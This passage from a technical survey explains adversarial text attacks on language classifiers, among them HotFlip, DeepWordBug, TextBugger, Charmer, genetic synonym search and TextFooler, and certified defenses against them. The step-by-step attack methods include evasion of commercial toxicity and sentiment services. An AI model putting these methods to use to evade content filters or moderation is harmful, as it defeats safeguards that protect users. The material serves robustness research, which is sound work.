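The same formula can rank replacements for whole words if the one-hot vector has an entry for each word in the vocabulary. But the most damaging replacement for "good" may well be "bad", which changes the correct answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore constrained their attack on a sentiment classifier. The two words had to be the same part of speech, and their embeddings needed a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction). The attacker also couldn't replace stop words, such as "the" and "of", or swap in another form of the same word.

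Few candidate replacements were left, and the gradient could only rank them. With one or two replacements, the attack produced only 41 adversarial examples, from 2% of the test sentences that the model had classified correctly. In one of them, replacing "good" with "terrific" fooled the classifier on the sentence "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". A survey, *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), describes the method as unsuitable for large experiments because it produces so few examples.

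### How good the estimate is

HotFlip's estimate can be wrong, because swapping a letter is not a small step. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, tested a variant that uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist and then runs the model on the shortlisted edits. They attacked a classifier of toxic comments and counted the letter changes needed to alter its answer:

| Method | Average letter changes |
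|---|---|
| Random changes | 56.0 |
| HotFlip, beam of 1 | 13.8 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 |
| Shortlist, then check | 3.2 |

Checking took nearly three times as long as the beam search with a width of 10. Gil and colleagues also trained a second network to imitate HotFlip's edits, which made an attack 19 to 39 times faster and removed the need for the victim model's gradients. They used this network to attack Perspective, Google's toxicity service, whose weights are not public. The attack changed Perspective's label from toxic to uncertain or non-toxic on 42% of 136 comments.

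For whole tokens, the gradient only roughly predicts which replacement is best. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) reports that the gradient's top-ranked replacement was the best one only 9% of the time, and that the best one was in the top ten 58% of the time. A model's owner can also deliberately make the gradient misleading. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a sentiment model altered so that its gradients pointed to stop words, which led HotFlip to try replacing those before the words that mattered.

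Subwords are a more basic obstacle because HotFlip's character scoring works only on character-level models, as Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. When a typo splits a token into several, there is no single one-hot entry to flip. Researchers still use the formula to swap whole tokens. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to a model's written reasoning to find the token changes that would most harm another model trained on that text. An attacker can also use the same gradient to push a model toward a chosen output or to pick a new name for a variable in a program.

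*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients only to find the important words in a prompt. It then generates random typos in those words and runs the model to see which typo is worst. Four such edits cut the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on GSM8K maths problems from 43.7% to 27.1%, while four random typos cut it to 39.2%. The same edited questions cut the accuracy of a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, from 68.5% to 57.9%, though both models are now old.

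Gan and colleagues' search favours typos that make the model more likely to reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." But they used this target reply only to guide the search. They measured accuracy, so any wrong number counted as a success.

### DeepWordBug and TextBugger

An attacker without access to gradients can still find the important words by removing them and watching the model's confidence. DeepWordBug, the attack from Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues' (2018) *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, does this in several ways. The simplest replaces each word in turn with "unknown" and records how far the score for the model's original answer falls. Another compares the model's scores for the end of the text with and without the word. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", it subtracts the score for "restaurant"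 from the score for "favorite restaurant".

The attack then misspells the highest-ranked words with a random swap, substitution, deletion or insertion, so that "artist" becomes "artsit", "arxist", "artst" or "articst". It doesn't test which misspelling is worst. This hardly matters against a model with a fixed vocabulary, because the model replaces almost any misspelling with "unknown".

Across eight datasets, the best scoring method removed an average of 68% of a word-based model's accuracy and 49% of a character-based model's. Ranking words by gradient removed only 16% and 22%. Gao and colleagues concluded that the gradient is a poor measure of importance. This result isn't evidence against HotFlip, because their ranking used only the gradient at the original word, whereas HotFlip also accounts for the replacement.

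On AG News the attack had a generous budget of 30 edits per article. Articles averaged 41 words, so this was enough to misspell about three words in four. Accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3%. Random misspellings with the same nominal budget lowered it only to 89.3%. That is hard to believe if so few words were left intact, so the random attack probably changed less text than its budget allowed.

Gao and colleagues also noticed that the attack was better at getting ordinary email classified as spam than at getting spam through the filter, the result a spammer wants. In their collection of emails, 70% of the "unknown" words were in spam, so replacing words with "unknown" pushed the classifier towards spam. Even with only two labels, a success rate averaged over both can be a poor measure of how often an attacker would get the error they want.

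*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) is more selective. It ranks the sentences, then the words within them, by their effect on the model's confidence. For each word it generates five alternatives: an inserted space, a deleted letter, two swapped letters, a lookalike or neighbouring character (such as "0" for "o"), and a word with a similar embedding. It keeps whichever lowers the model's confidence most, and stops when the label changes. If the attacker has the model's weights, the attack ranks words using gradients instead of by deleting them.

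Li and colleagues tried both attacks on commercial sentiment services, using film reviews from IMDB. They also passed the altered reviews through Microsoft's spellchecker. These are the success rates:

| Service | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | DeepWordBug, spell-checked | TextBugger, spell-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 43.6% | 70.1% | 15.9% | 22.2% |
| IBM Watson | 34.5% | 97.1% | 12.2% | 27.1% |
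| Microsoft Azure | 56.3% | 100% | 15.9% | 32.2% |
| Amazon AWS | 68.1% | 100% | 9.8% | 20.8% |

TextBugger changed between 1.2% and 8.6% of the words on these services, while DeepWordBug changed a fixed 10%. Human readers still gave 94.9% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 95.5% of unaltered ones. All the attacks were untargeted. Li and colleagues say a targeted version would only have to rank words by the gradient for the target label instead of the correct one, but they did not try it.

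TextBugger has not kept its lead in every test. *ReinforceBug* (2021), which proposes a rival attack, reports that TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average in its tests and damaged 97.67% of the web addresses in a set of tweets. This damage matters because a phishing message needs a working link. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests on BERT, DeepWordBug did better than TextBugger on AG News (60.5% against 50.9%) and on short film reviews (81.4% against 68.5%).

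Their own attack, Charmer, beat both. It puts a test character at every position to find where the model is most sensitive, then tries every character at those positions. On AG News it succeeded 98.5% of the time with an average of 3.7 character edits, against 11.8 for DeepWordBug. On Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, a faster version succeeded on 95.5% of the film reviews, against 50.8% for DeepWordBug. So the older attacks did worse on larger models partly because they searched poorly for edits.

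DeepWordBug is still used to test models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) applied it to models that judge which of two long answers is better. The attack changed the choice of ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, in 25% of cases. The same altered texts lowered GPT-4o's performance as a judge by about 10%.

### Training on chosen typos

If a model can learn to handle random typos by training on them, it might also learn to handle chosen ones. HotFlip is fast enough to generate new adversarial examples throughout training. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared this with two cheaper kinds of training, then attacked each of the resulting AG News classifiers with the full beam search:

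| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random letter changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's letter changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's edits helped most and also improved accuracy on clean text, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. To save time, the training used a weaker attack that computed the gradient once and made all its flips together, while the test attack recomputed the gradient after every flip.

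Other researchers reported much larger gains. Training on DeepWordBug's examples raised a model's accuracy on such examples from about 12% to 62%. Training on TextBugger's examples cut the attack's success rate against one IMDB classifier from 86.7% to 11.6%. However, Li and colleagues seem to have tested their retrained model on examples made for the old one, so their result doesn't show how well it would resist a new attack. When Pruthi and colleagues searched for new edits against a retrained BERT model, its accuracy under one-character attacks was only 47.0%, up from 45.8% before retraining. The retrained models did well on misspellings they had seen in training but did poorly when the attacks changed new words.

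### Recognising the words first

Pruthi and colleagues' own defense leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a second model in front of it to predict the intended words from the misspelled sentence. This model represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between. Swapping two inner letters therefore has no effect, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. For other errors, the model also uses the surrounding words.

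The model knows only 10,000 words, so Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling the rest: leave the word as it is, ask a less accurate model with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with a neutral word such as "a". They compared these with After the Deadline, an ordinary spellchecker:

| Defense for BERT | Words wrongly recognised | Accuracy, 1 edit | Accuracy, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
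| None | – | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Leave unknown words | 10.2% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Ask the larger model | 6.9% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Use a neutral word | 10.6% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Pruthi and colleagues found that a less accurate corrector gave the best defense, which they explain by how few different outputs it gave an attacker to choose from. Their measure, sensitivity, is the number of different outputs an attacker can get from the corrector as a share of the edits tried. It was 30.3% when the corrector left unknown words unchanged and 11.3% when it replaced them with a neutral word, "a". This defense also removes rare words that were spelled correctly. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same, it lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84%, partly by changing names.

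These results are for one or two edits per sentence. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, allowed a typo in every word, and BERT's average accuracy over six tasks fell to 35.3% even with Pruthi and colleagues' corrector. The paper's defense instead groups words that can turn into the same typo, as "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut", and gives the classifier only a code for the group. Most typos then leave the classifier's input unchanged, and few enough possible inputs remain to check them all. Accuracy was 71.3% against every combination of typos they allowed.

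Both defenses depend on rules that limit the attacker's typos. The attacker may not change the first or last letter of a word, edit words of fewer than four letters, edit a word twice, or use anything but lowercase English letters. Under these rules, Charmer succeeded on 70.3% of film reviews against Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser and on 1.0% against Jones and colleagues' grouped codes. Without the rules, it succeeded on every review against both defenses, and needed an average of only 1.3 edits against the word recogniser. Dropping a single rule raised its success rate against the grouped codes to as much as 98.1%.

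## The genetic attack: searching through synonyms, and training with guarantees against it

Replacing words with synonyms gets past a spellchecker because every word in the altered text is real. HotFlip could replace whole words, but it fooled Ebrahimi and colleagues' classifier on only 2% of sentences once they added constraints on meaning. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, did far better without gradients. Their black-box, score-based attack is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate texts and breeds new ones from the most promising.

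### Telling synonyms from antonyms

The attack needs a list of synonyms for almost any word. Embeddings are an easy source of candidates, but these can include antonyms. GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, gives similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts, as antonyms do, since people write about expensive restaurants in much the same way as inexpensive ones. In GloVe, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west".

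Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, fixed much of this by adjusting finished embeddings with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Let $d$ be the distance between two words, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It is 0 if the embeddings point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Counter-fitting moves the embeddings so as to minimise the sum of three costs:

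- An antonym pair costs $\max(0, 1 - d)$, which pushes the two words apart until they are at right angles.
- A synonym pair costs $d$, which pulls the two words together.
- Two words that were close neighbours to begin with cost $\max(0, d_{\text{new}} - d_{\text{old}})$, so the method pays for pulling them apart.

The last term of the objective preserves the information in the GloVe vectors about words on neither list. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, and the procedure took under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

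The example of "afford" shows that neighbours after counter-fitting are not always synonyms. The new neighbours of "British" included "London" and "BBC". With a different set of starting embeddings, counter-fitting still left "bride" much too close to "groom", and "breakfast" to "dinner". *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), which proposes a successor, points out that counter-fitting moves the two words of a pair without taking into account their resulting positions relative to other words.

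### One generation of the attack

The attack takes a text and a target label. Its basic step, called Perturb, changes one word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space, and drop any at a distance of more than 0.5. (This is ordinary straight-line distance, not $d$.)
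3. Use a language model to score how well each neighbour fits the surrounding words, and keep the best four.
4. Try each of the four in the text, query the attacked model, and keep the one that gives the target label the highest probability.

The attack applies Perturb to the original text 60 times to get its first population. It then breeds new populations of 60 for up to 20 generations. In an invented example with a population of four, the text is "A terrible film with a dull plot and wooden acting", the target label is positive, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.10.

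Suppose Perturb picks "terrible", and the language model leaves "awful", "horrible", "dreadful" and "horrific". The model under attack gives these versions probabilities of 0.11, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.24 of being positive, so Perturb chooses "horrific". Three more calls complete the population:

| Candidate | Change | Probability of positive | Chance of selection as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | terrible → horrific | 0.24 | 30% |
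| B | film → movie | 0.12 | 15% |
| C | dull → drab | 0.30 | 37.5% |
| D | acting → performing | 0.14 | 17.5% |

None of the candidates has reached the target label, so the attack creates a new generation. It copies C, the best of them, into the next population unchanged. To fill each remaining place, it draws two parents at random, with chances proportional to their probabilities in the table. Suppose it draws A and C. At each position in the sentence, the child takes the word from either parent with equal probability. One time in four, the child gets both "horrific" and "drab", and reads "A horrific film with a drab plot and wooden acting". Suppose the model gives this sentence a 0.46 probability of being positive.

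Finally, the attack applies Perturb to the child. This time it happens to pick "drab" and replaces it with "sombre", which raises the probability to 0.53. The model now labels the text positive, and the attack stops with two of the ten words changed.

Combining parents can find pairs of changes that a greedy search would miss, but it takes many queries. With 60 candidates and four replacements to try for each, a full run of 20 generations needs just under 5,000 queries.

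The last step of the example also shows a weakness. "Sombre" is a neighbour of "drab", not of "dull", so the word has moved two steps from the original. Jia and colleagues call this semantic drift, and found that repeated steps can take a word far from its original meaning. When they grouped together all words connected by a chain of neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words fell into a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

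### How well it worked

Alzantot and colleagues attacked two small classifiers. One labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 90% accuracy. The other read pairs of sentences from the SNLI dataset and decided, with 83% accuracy, whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. The researchers attacked 1,000 reviews and 500 sentence pairs that the models had classified correctly, and counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 20% of the words in a review or 25% of those in an SNLI sentence.

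| | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, genetic attack | 97% | 14.7% |
| IMDB, Perturb applied greedily | 52% | 19% |
| SNLI, genetic attack | 70% | 23% |

The greedy version repeats the same basic step on one text rather than a population, so the gap between 52% and 97% comes from breeding. On SNLI the greedy version never succeeded within the limit. The attacker could change only the second sentence of each pair, which averaged nine words, so the 25% limit usually allowed two changed words.

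In one review, the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" in three places, "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier's prediction changed from negative with 78.0% confidence to positive with 59.8% confidence.

Twenty volunteers then read 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also rated how similar 100 altered reviews were to the originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues interpret this as a small difference, but 2.23 is close to the middle of the scale. The study covered only film reviews. Later studies have used human raters to re-examine the attack's output.

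### The target label

IMDB has only two labels, so the 97% doesn't show whether the attack can produce a chosen error. The SNLI result does show this, because the attack had to turn entailment into contradiction or contradiction into entailment, and an answer of "neutral" did not count. The SNLI attack was therefore targeted, although some later descriptions treat the method as untargeted only.

In one pair, the first sentence was "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the second was "A runner wants to head for the finish line." The model answered "entailment" with 86% confidence. When the attack replaced "runner" with "racer" in the second sentence, the model's answer changed to "contradiction" with 43% confidence, the highest of the three labels.

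The 70% is therefore a targeted success rate, and the untargeted rate would be at least as high. The target was probably fairly hard to reach, since neutral seems to lie between the other two labels in meaning. The algorithm doesn't depend on there being three labels. Perturb and the selection of parents both use the probability of label $t$, so an attacker could choose $t$ from a hundred labels.

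### A version from 2026

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) proposes GAversary, a recent untargeted descendant of the genetic attack. GAversary scores each candidate by how far the correct label still leads. To find replacements for a word, it hides the word, estimates an embedding for the gap from up to four words on either side, and takes the words closest to that estimate rather than the neighbours of the original word.

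They compared it with two other attacks that replace words. BAE takes its replacements from BERT's predictions for a hidden word, and A2T uses gradients to decide which words to replace. The figures show each model's accuracy:

| | No attack | A2T | BAE | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, small convolutional network | 76.8% | 44.3% | 27.6% | 5.8% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 84.2% | 59.8% | 36.5% | 19.5% |
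| AG News, small convolutional network | 91.6% | 82.2% | 73.9% | 56.9% |
| AG News, BERT | 95.1% | 82.9% | 81.6% | 73.2% |

Part of this advantage comes from looser rules. GAversary changed about 21% of the words in the film reviews, against 12% to 14% for the other attacks. It also does not require replacements to preserve the part of speech or the sentence's meaning, so a new word can fit the gap but mean something different. In one news article it turned "Congress" into "Senate", and in several texts it replaced "the" with "per". The comparison is also hard to reproduce exactly, because the paper gives the population size as 60 in one place and 20 in another. All the models GAversary attacked date from 2018 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

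### Why more training examples didn't help

Alzantot and colleagues tried to defend their sentiment classifier by generating 1,000 adversarial examples, adding them to the 25,000 training reviews and training a new model from scratch. The new model classified nearly all of those 1,000 examples correctly, but it was no harder to attack on new reviews.

That is not surprising, since a typical review has $10^{31}$ permitted versions. Jia and colleagues used more random examples, adding four randomly altered versions of every training review. Accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 7.9% to 35.2%, but the model still misclassified most reviews.

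Their own solution was to train the model so that they could prove it safe against every permitted version of an input at once. Such a proof, called a certificate, guarantees that no combination of replacements from a fixed set changes the model's answer on one particular input.

### How a certificate works

A very simple model shows how to prove something about $10^{31}$ texts. Suppose a sentiment model gives every word a score, adds the scores, and labels the text "positive" if the total is above zero. The text is "charming little film". Each word can stay as it is or be replaced by one of eight permitted synonyms, so there are $9^3 = 729$ possible sentences.

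| Word | Score | Lowest score among its nine options |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| little | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| film | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.3 |

The attacker lowers the sentence's score most by picking the lowest-scoring option for every word. The resulting sentence still scores 0.3, so all 729 sentences are positive. This check takes 27 word scores instead of 729 sentence scores. For a text of 100 words, it would take 900 word scores instead of about $10^{95}$ sentence scores.

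The test is also exact in this model. If the lowest score among the options for "charming" were 0.4, the worst total would be −0.2, and the three lowest-scoring options together would form a real adversarial example.

A neural network doesn't simply add up word scores, so Jia and colleagues used a method called interval bound propagation. It starts with the embeddings of a word's options and records the lowest and highest value in each position. If $\phi(w)_j$ is the $j$-th number in the embedding of $w$, and $S$ is the set of options, the limits are

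$$\ell_j = \min_{w \in S} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_j = \max_{w \in S} \phi(w)_j$$

The method then computes limits for each unit in the next layer. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses each input's lower limit where the weight is positive and its upper limit where the weight is negative. Jia and colleagues derived similar rules for the multiplications and attention weights that language models use. The method finally computes lower and upper limits on the model's loss, and if even the upper limit corresponds to a correct answer, it certifies the text.

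Applied to an ordinary model, these limits are far too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues therefore made them part of training. The model minimises a mixture of its normal loss and the upper limit on its loss, $u^{\text{final}}$:

$$(1 - \kappa) \cdot \text{loss} + \kappa \cdot u^{\text{final}}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much weight the worst case gets. They began with very narrow intervals around each word and widened them gradually to full size. Using full-size intervals from the start cost 5 points of certified accuracy. They also let the model learn its own adjustment of the embeddings, so that a word's options fit more snugly into a box. Without it, they could certify at most 52.2% of the reviews in their development set.

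These are the results for a convolutional network on IMDB and a simpler model on SNLI that adds up word embeddings:

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary training | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, certified training | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, ordinary training | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, certified training | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

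Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. The model's true accuracy against the worst permitted replacements lies between the values in the last two columns, because the attack may have missed replacements that would fool the model, and the proof may have failed on texts where no such replacements exist. For the certified IMDB model, it is between 74.2% and 75.0%. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours on the same reviews.

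Training with the guarantee lowered accuracy by 8 points on ordinary reviews and 4 on SNLI. The guarantee also covers a slightly different attack from the original. Jia and colleagues fixed the permitted replacements for each word in advance, based on the original text, and let the attacker change every word. Their attacker can change more words than Alzantot and colleagues allowed, but can't drift through successive replacements, so a second step from "drab" to "sombre" could fall outside the guarantee.

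### Why the limits widen in deep networks

Interval bounds do not track how values are related. Suppose a number $x$ in an embedding can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and two units in the first layer both copy it. A unit in the second layer subtracts one copy from the other, so the result is always 0. But the interval method uses only the range of each copy, so it gives the difference a range from −1 to 1. The method then uses that range as input to the next layer, where it introduces more error.

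These errors can multiply with every layer. If each layer doubled the excess width, the 12 layers of the standard BERT model would multiply it by 4,096. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* and got no usable result. Jia and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in networks that read a text word by word, where each word adds a step to the calculation. Their best model of that kind reached a certified accuracy of 63.0% on IMDB.

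A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) applies a related method, CROWN, to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It describes the method as "sound but incomplete", meaning that it can miss a true claim but never certifies a false one. CROWN bounds each output by linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers, which would let the two copies of $x$ cancel in the subtraction example.

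Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the intervals out of the deep part of the network. A shallow encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, and interval bounds limit how far any combination of synonyms can move that list. The system then makes many copies of the list, adds random noise to each, has BERT classify them all, and takes the majority vote as its answer.

If a share $p$ of the noisy copies get the winning label, a known theorem says that the vote can't change unless the list moves further than

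$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 1$ and 98% of the votes, $R$ is about 2.05. If the synonyms can move the list by at most 1.5, the answer is safe, however deep BERT is. Because the system estimates $p$ from a sample of 30,000 noisy copies, each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

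Zhao and colleagues compared certified accuracy using the same table of synonyms for every method. SAFER, one of the rivals, also takes a vote, but over random synonym replacements:

| | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, shallow network | 68.6% | 83.8% |
| SAFER, with BERT | 69.2% | 80.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, with BERT | 76.5% | 90.6% |

The figure for interval bounds on IMDB is lower than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reported, probably because Zhao and colleagues left out the language-model filter and so gave the attacker more replacements to choose from.

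Voting also works on models whose weights are secret. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. The method keeps some of the words in a text, replaces the others with synonyms, and takes a vote over 1,000 such versions. If a version keeps three words out of ten, a word the attacker changed has a 70% chance of being replaced. On average, the method certified film-review sentences against changes to 1.58 words, news articles against 3.51 and GSM8K maths problems against 1.16.

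These guarantees are much smaller than those of Jia and colleagues, who allowed every word to change. They may also be weaker than they look, because the proof assumes that the attack doesn't affect versions in which the changed word isn't kept. But the method replaces that word with one of its synonyms, so the attacker's choice can still affect the result.

### Growth bounds

Interval bounds also cost clean accuracy and training time. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, tried to reduce both by limiting how steeply a model's outputs can respond to its inputs. Their growth bound matrix contains a number $M_{ij}$ for each output $i$ and input $j$, and the slope of that output with respect to that input never exceeds it. If an attacker changes the inputs by amounts $\delta_j$, the output can change by at most

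$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij} |\delta_j|$$

If a synonym changes three inputs by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the matching limits are 2, 1 and 3, the output can move by at most 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. Training adds the sum of all the $M_{ij}$ to the loss, which makes the model less sensitive overall. A training pass took 25 seconds for a network that reads IMDB reviews in both directions, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds.

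Bouri and Saoud report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, 16.7 points above interval bounds. This figure is the model's accuracy under one attack, which moves a swarm of candidates through possible substitutions and takes its synonyms from a different source. A stronger attack could lower it, so it isn't certified in the sense used by Jia and colleagues. Bouri and Saoud used the matrix as a penalty during training and report no proofs for individual reviews.

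In a 2026 follow-up, *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud also limit the model's curvature, meaning how quickly its slopes change. They present the result as a tighter guarantee, but their new inequality adds a non-negative term to the sum above. Since that sum is already a valid limit, the new limit cannot be tighter. Any benefit has to come from the effect of the extra penalty on training.

Their headline figure is 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten categories, and again it is accuracy under the swarm attack. They also counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the attack, and its clean accuracy was 63.3%. As a share of all questions, 90.7% becomes about 57%. The earlier method's figures appear to count all inputs, so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable as printed. This table converts the newer figures for the genetic attack on convolutional networks:

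| | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked | Yahoo!, clean | Yahoo!, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 76.0% | 63.1% | 54.9% |
| Growth bounds (2025) | 90.2% | 76.6% | 72.8% | 66.1% |
| With curvature (2026), as printed | 79.4% | 83.0% | 63.3% | 89.0% |
| With curvature (2026), share of all inputs | 79.4% | 65.9% | 63.3% | 56.3% |

On this reading, the 2025 method improved on interval bounds mainly in clean accuracy on IMDB and in both measures on Yahoo! Answers, while the 2026 method did worse than the 2025 method. Of the methods tested on IMDB, only interval bounds and voting provide a proof for each review.

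### What a proof says about targeted attacks

A proof against untargeted attacks also covers every target, because if the model gives the correct label $y$ for every permitted version of a text, no permitted version can get another label $t$. A certified SNLI pair is therefore safe from attackers who want "contradiction" or "neutral", as long as they stick to the same synonym sets. Bouri and Saoud object that real attackers have no reason to stick to those sets. The proof doesn't cover attackers who use other synonyms, typos or extra words.

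The reverse doesn't hold, because a text can be provably safe from one target and not from another. Suppose the correct answer is "entailment", and interval bounds give these ranges for the model's scores over all permitted versions:

| Label | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Neutral | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Contradiction | −2.0 | 0.5 |

The model cannot predict "contradiction", because that label's highest possible score is below the lowest possible score for "entailment". But "neutral" might reach 1.4 while "entailment" is at 1.0, so the pair gets no certificate. Jia and colleagues certified 72.7% of pairs on SNLI, so at least that share is safe from an attack aimed at any one label, including the switch from entailment to contradiction that Alzantot and colleagues tested.

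## TextFooler: replacing the most important words one at a time

The genetic attack needs many queries, partly because it picks the words to change at random. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which first measures how much the model relies on each word. It then replaces words, starting with those the model relies on most, until the label changes. The attack is black-box and score-based, and researchers still use it as a baseline for new synonym attacks.

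### Ranking the words

Like TextBugger, TextFooler deletes each word in turn and queries the model on what remains. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the probability the model gives to the correct label $Y$ for text $X$, and let $X_{\setminus w_i}$ be the text without word $w_i$. If the label stays the same, the importance of the word is the fall in that probability:

$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

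If the deletion changes the label to some other label $\bar{Y}$, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability:

$$I_{w_i} = \left(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})\right) + \left(F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w_i}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\right)$$

In an invented example, a news classifier with three labels reads "Firm launches cheap rocket to study storms", and the correct label is Sci/Tech:

| Deleted word | Sci/Tech | Business | World | Importance |
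|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| rocket | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 |
| study | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| storms | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| launches | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| to | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| cheap | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| firm | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 | −0.10 |

Only deleting "rocket" changes the label, so only its score includes the second term. TextFooler removes stop words such as "to" from the list and starts by replacing "rocket".

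### Replacing them

For each word on the list, the attack goes through four steps:

1. Collect up to 50 nearest neighbours in Mrkšić and colleagues' counter-fitted embeddings, the same source of synonyms as in the genetic attack, and keep those with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
2. Drop any that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and drop it if the sentence has changed too much. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers, measures the similarity.
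4. Query the model with each surviving version. If any of them changes the label, choose the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the version that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and go on to the next word.

Suppose the neighbours of "rocket" include "rocketing", which fails the part-of-speech check, and "missile", which fails the sentence check. That leaves "launcher", which lowers Sci/Tech to 0.60, and "booster", which lowers it to 0.52. The label is still Sci/Tech, so TextFooler keeps "booster" and turns to "study":

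| Replacement for "study" | Sci/Tech | Business | World | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| examine | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| investigate | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| analyse | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Both "investigate" and "analyse" change the label. TextFooler picks "investigate" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original. The headline becomes "Firm launches cheap booster to investigate storms", which the model labels World. The attack has used 13 queries, eight of them to rank the words.

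The second table shows that the attack is untargeted: TextFooler lowers the probability of Sci/Tech regardless of which label gains, and it stops once the predicted label is no longer Sci/Tech. One candidate word would have suited an attacker who wanted Business, but the search discarded it for a closer synonym. Jin and colleagues call their output "targeted adversarial texts" in the paper's conclusion, but the algorithm has no target label.

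TextFooler changes each word at most once, so a word can't drift from "dull" to "drab" to "sombre" as it can in the genetic attack. The sentence as a whole might still drift. Jin and colleagues say they compare each candidate with the original text, but their pseudocode compares it with the latest altered version, which would let small differences add up.

### How well it worked

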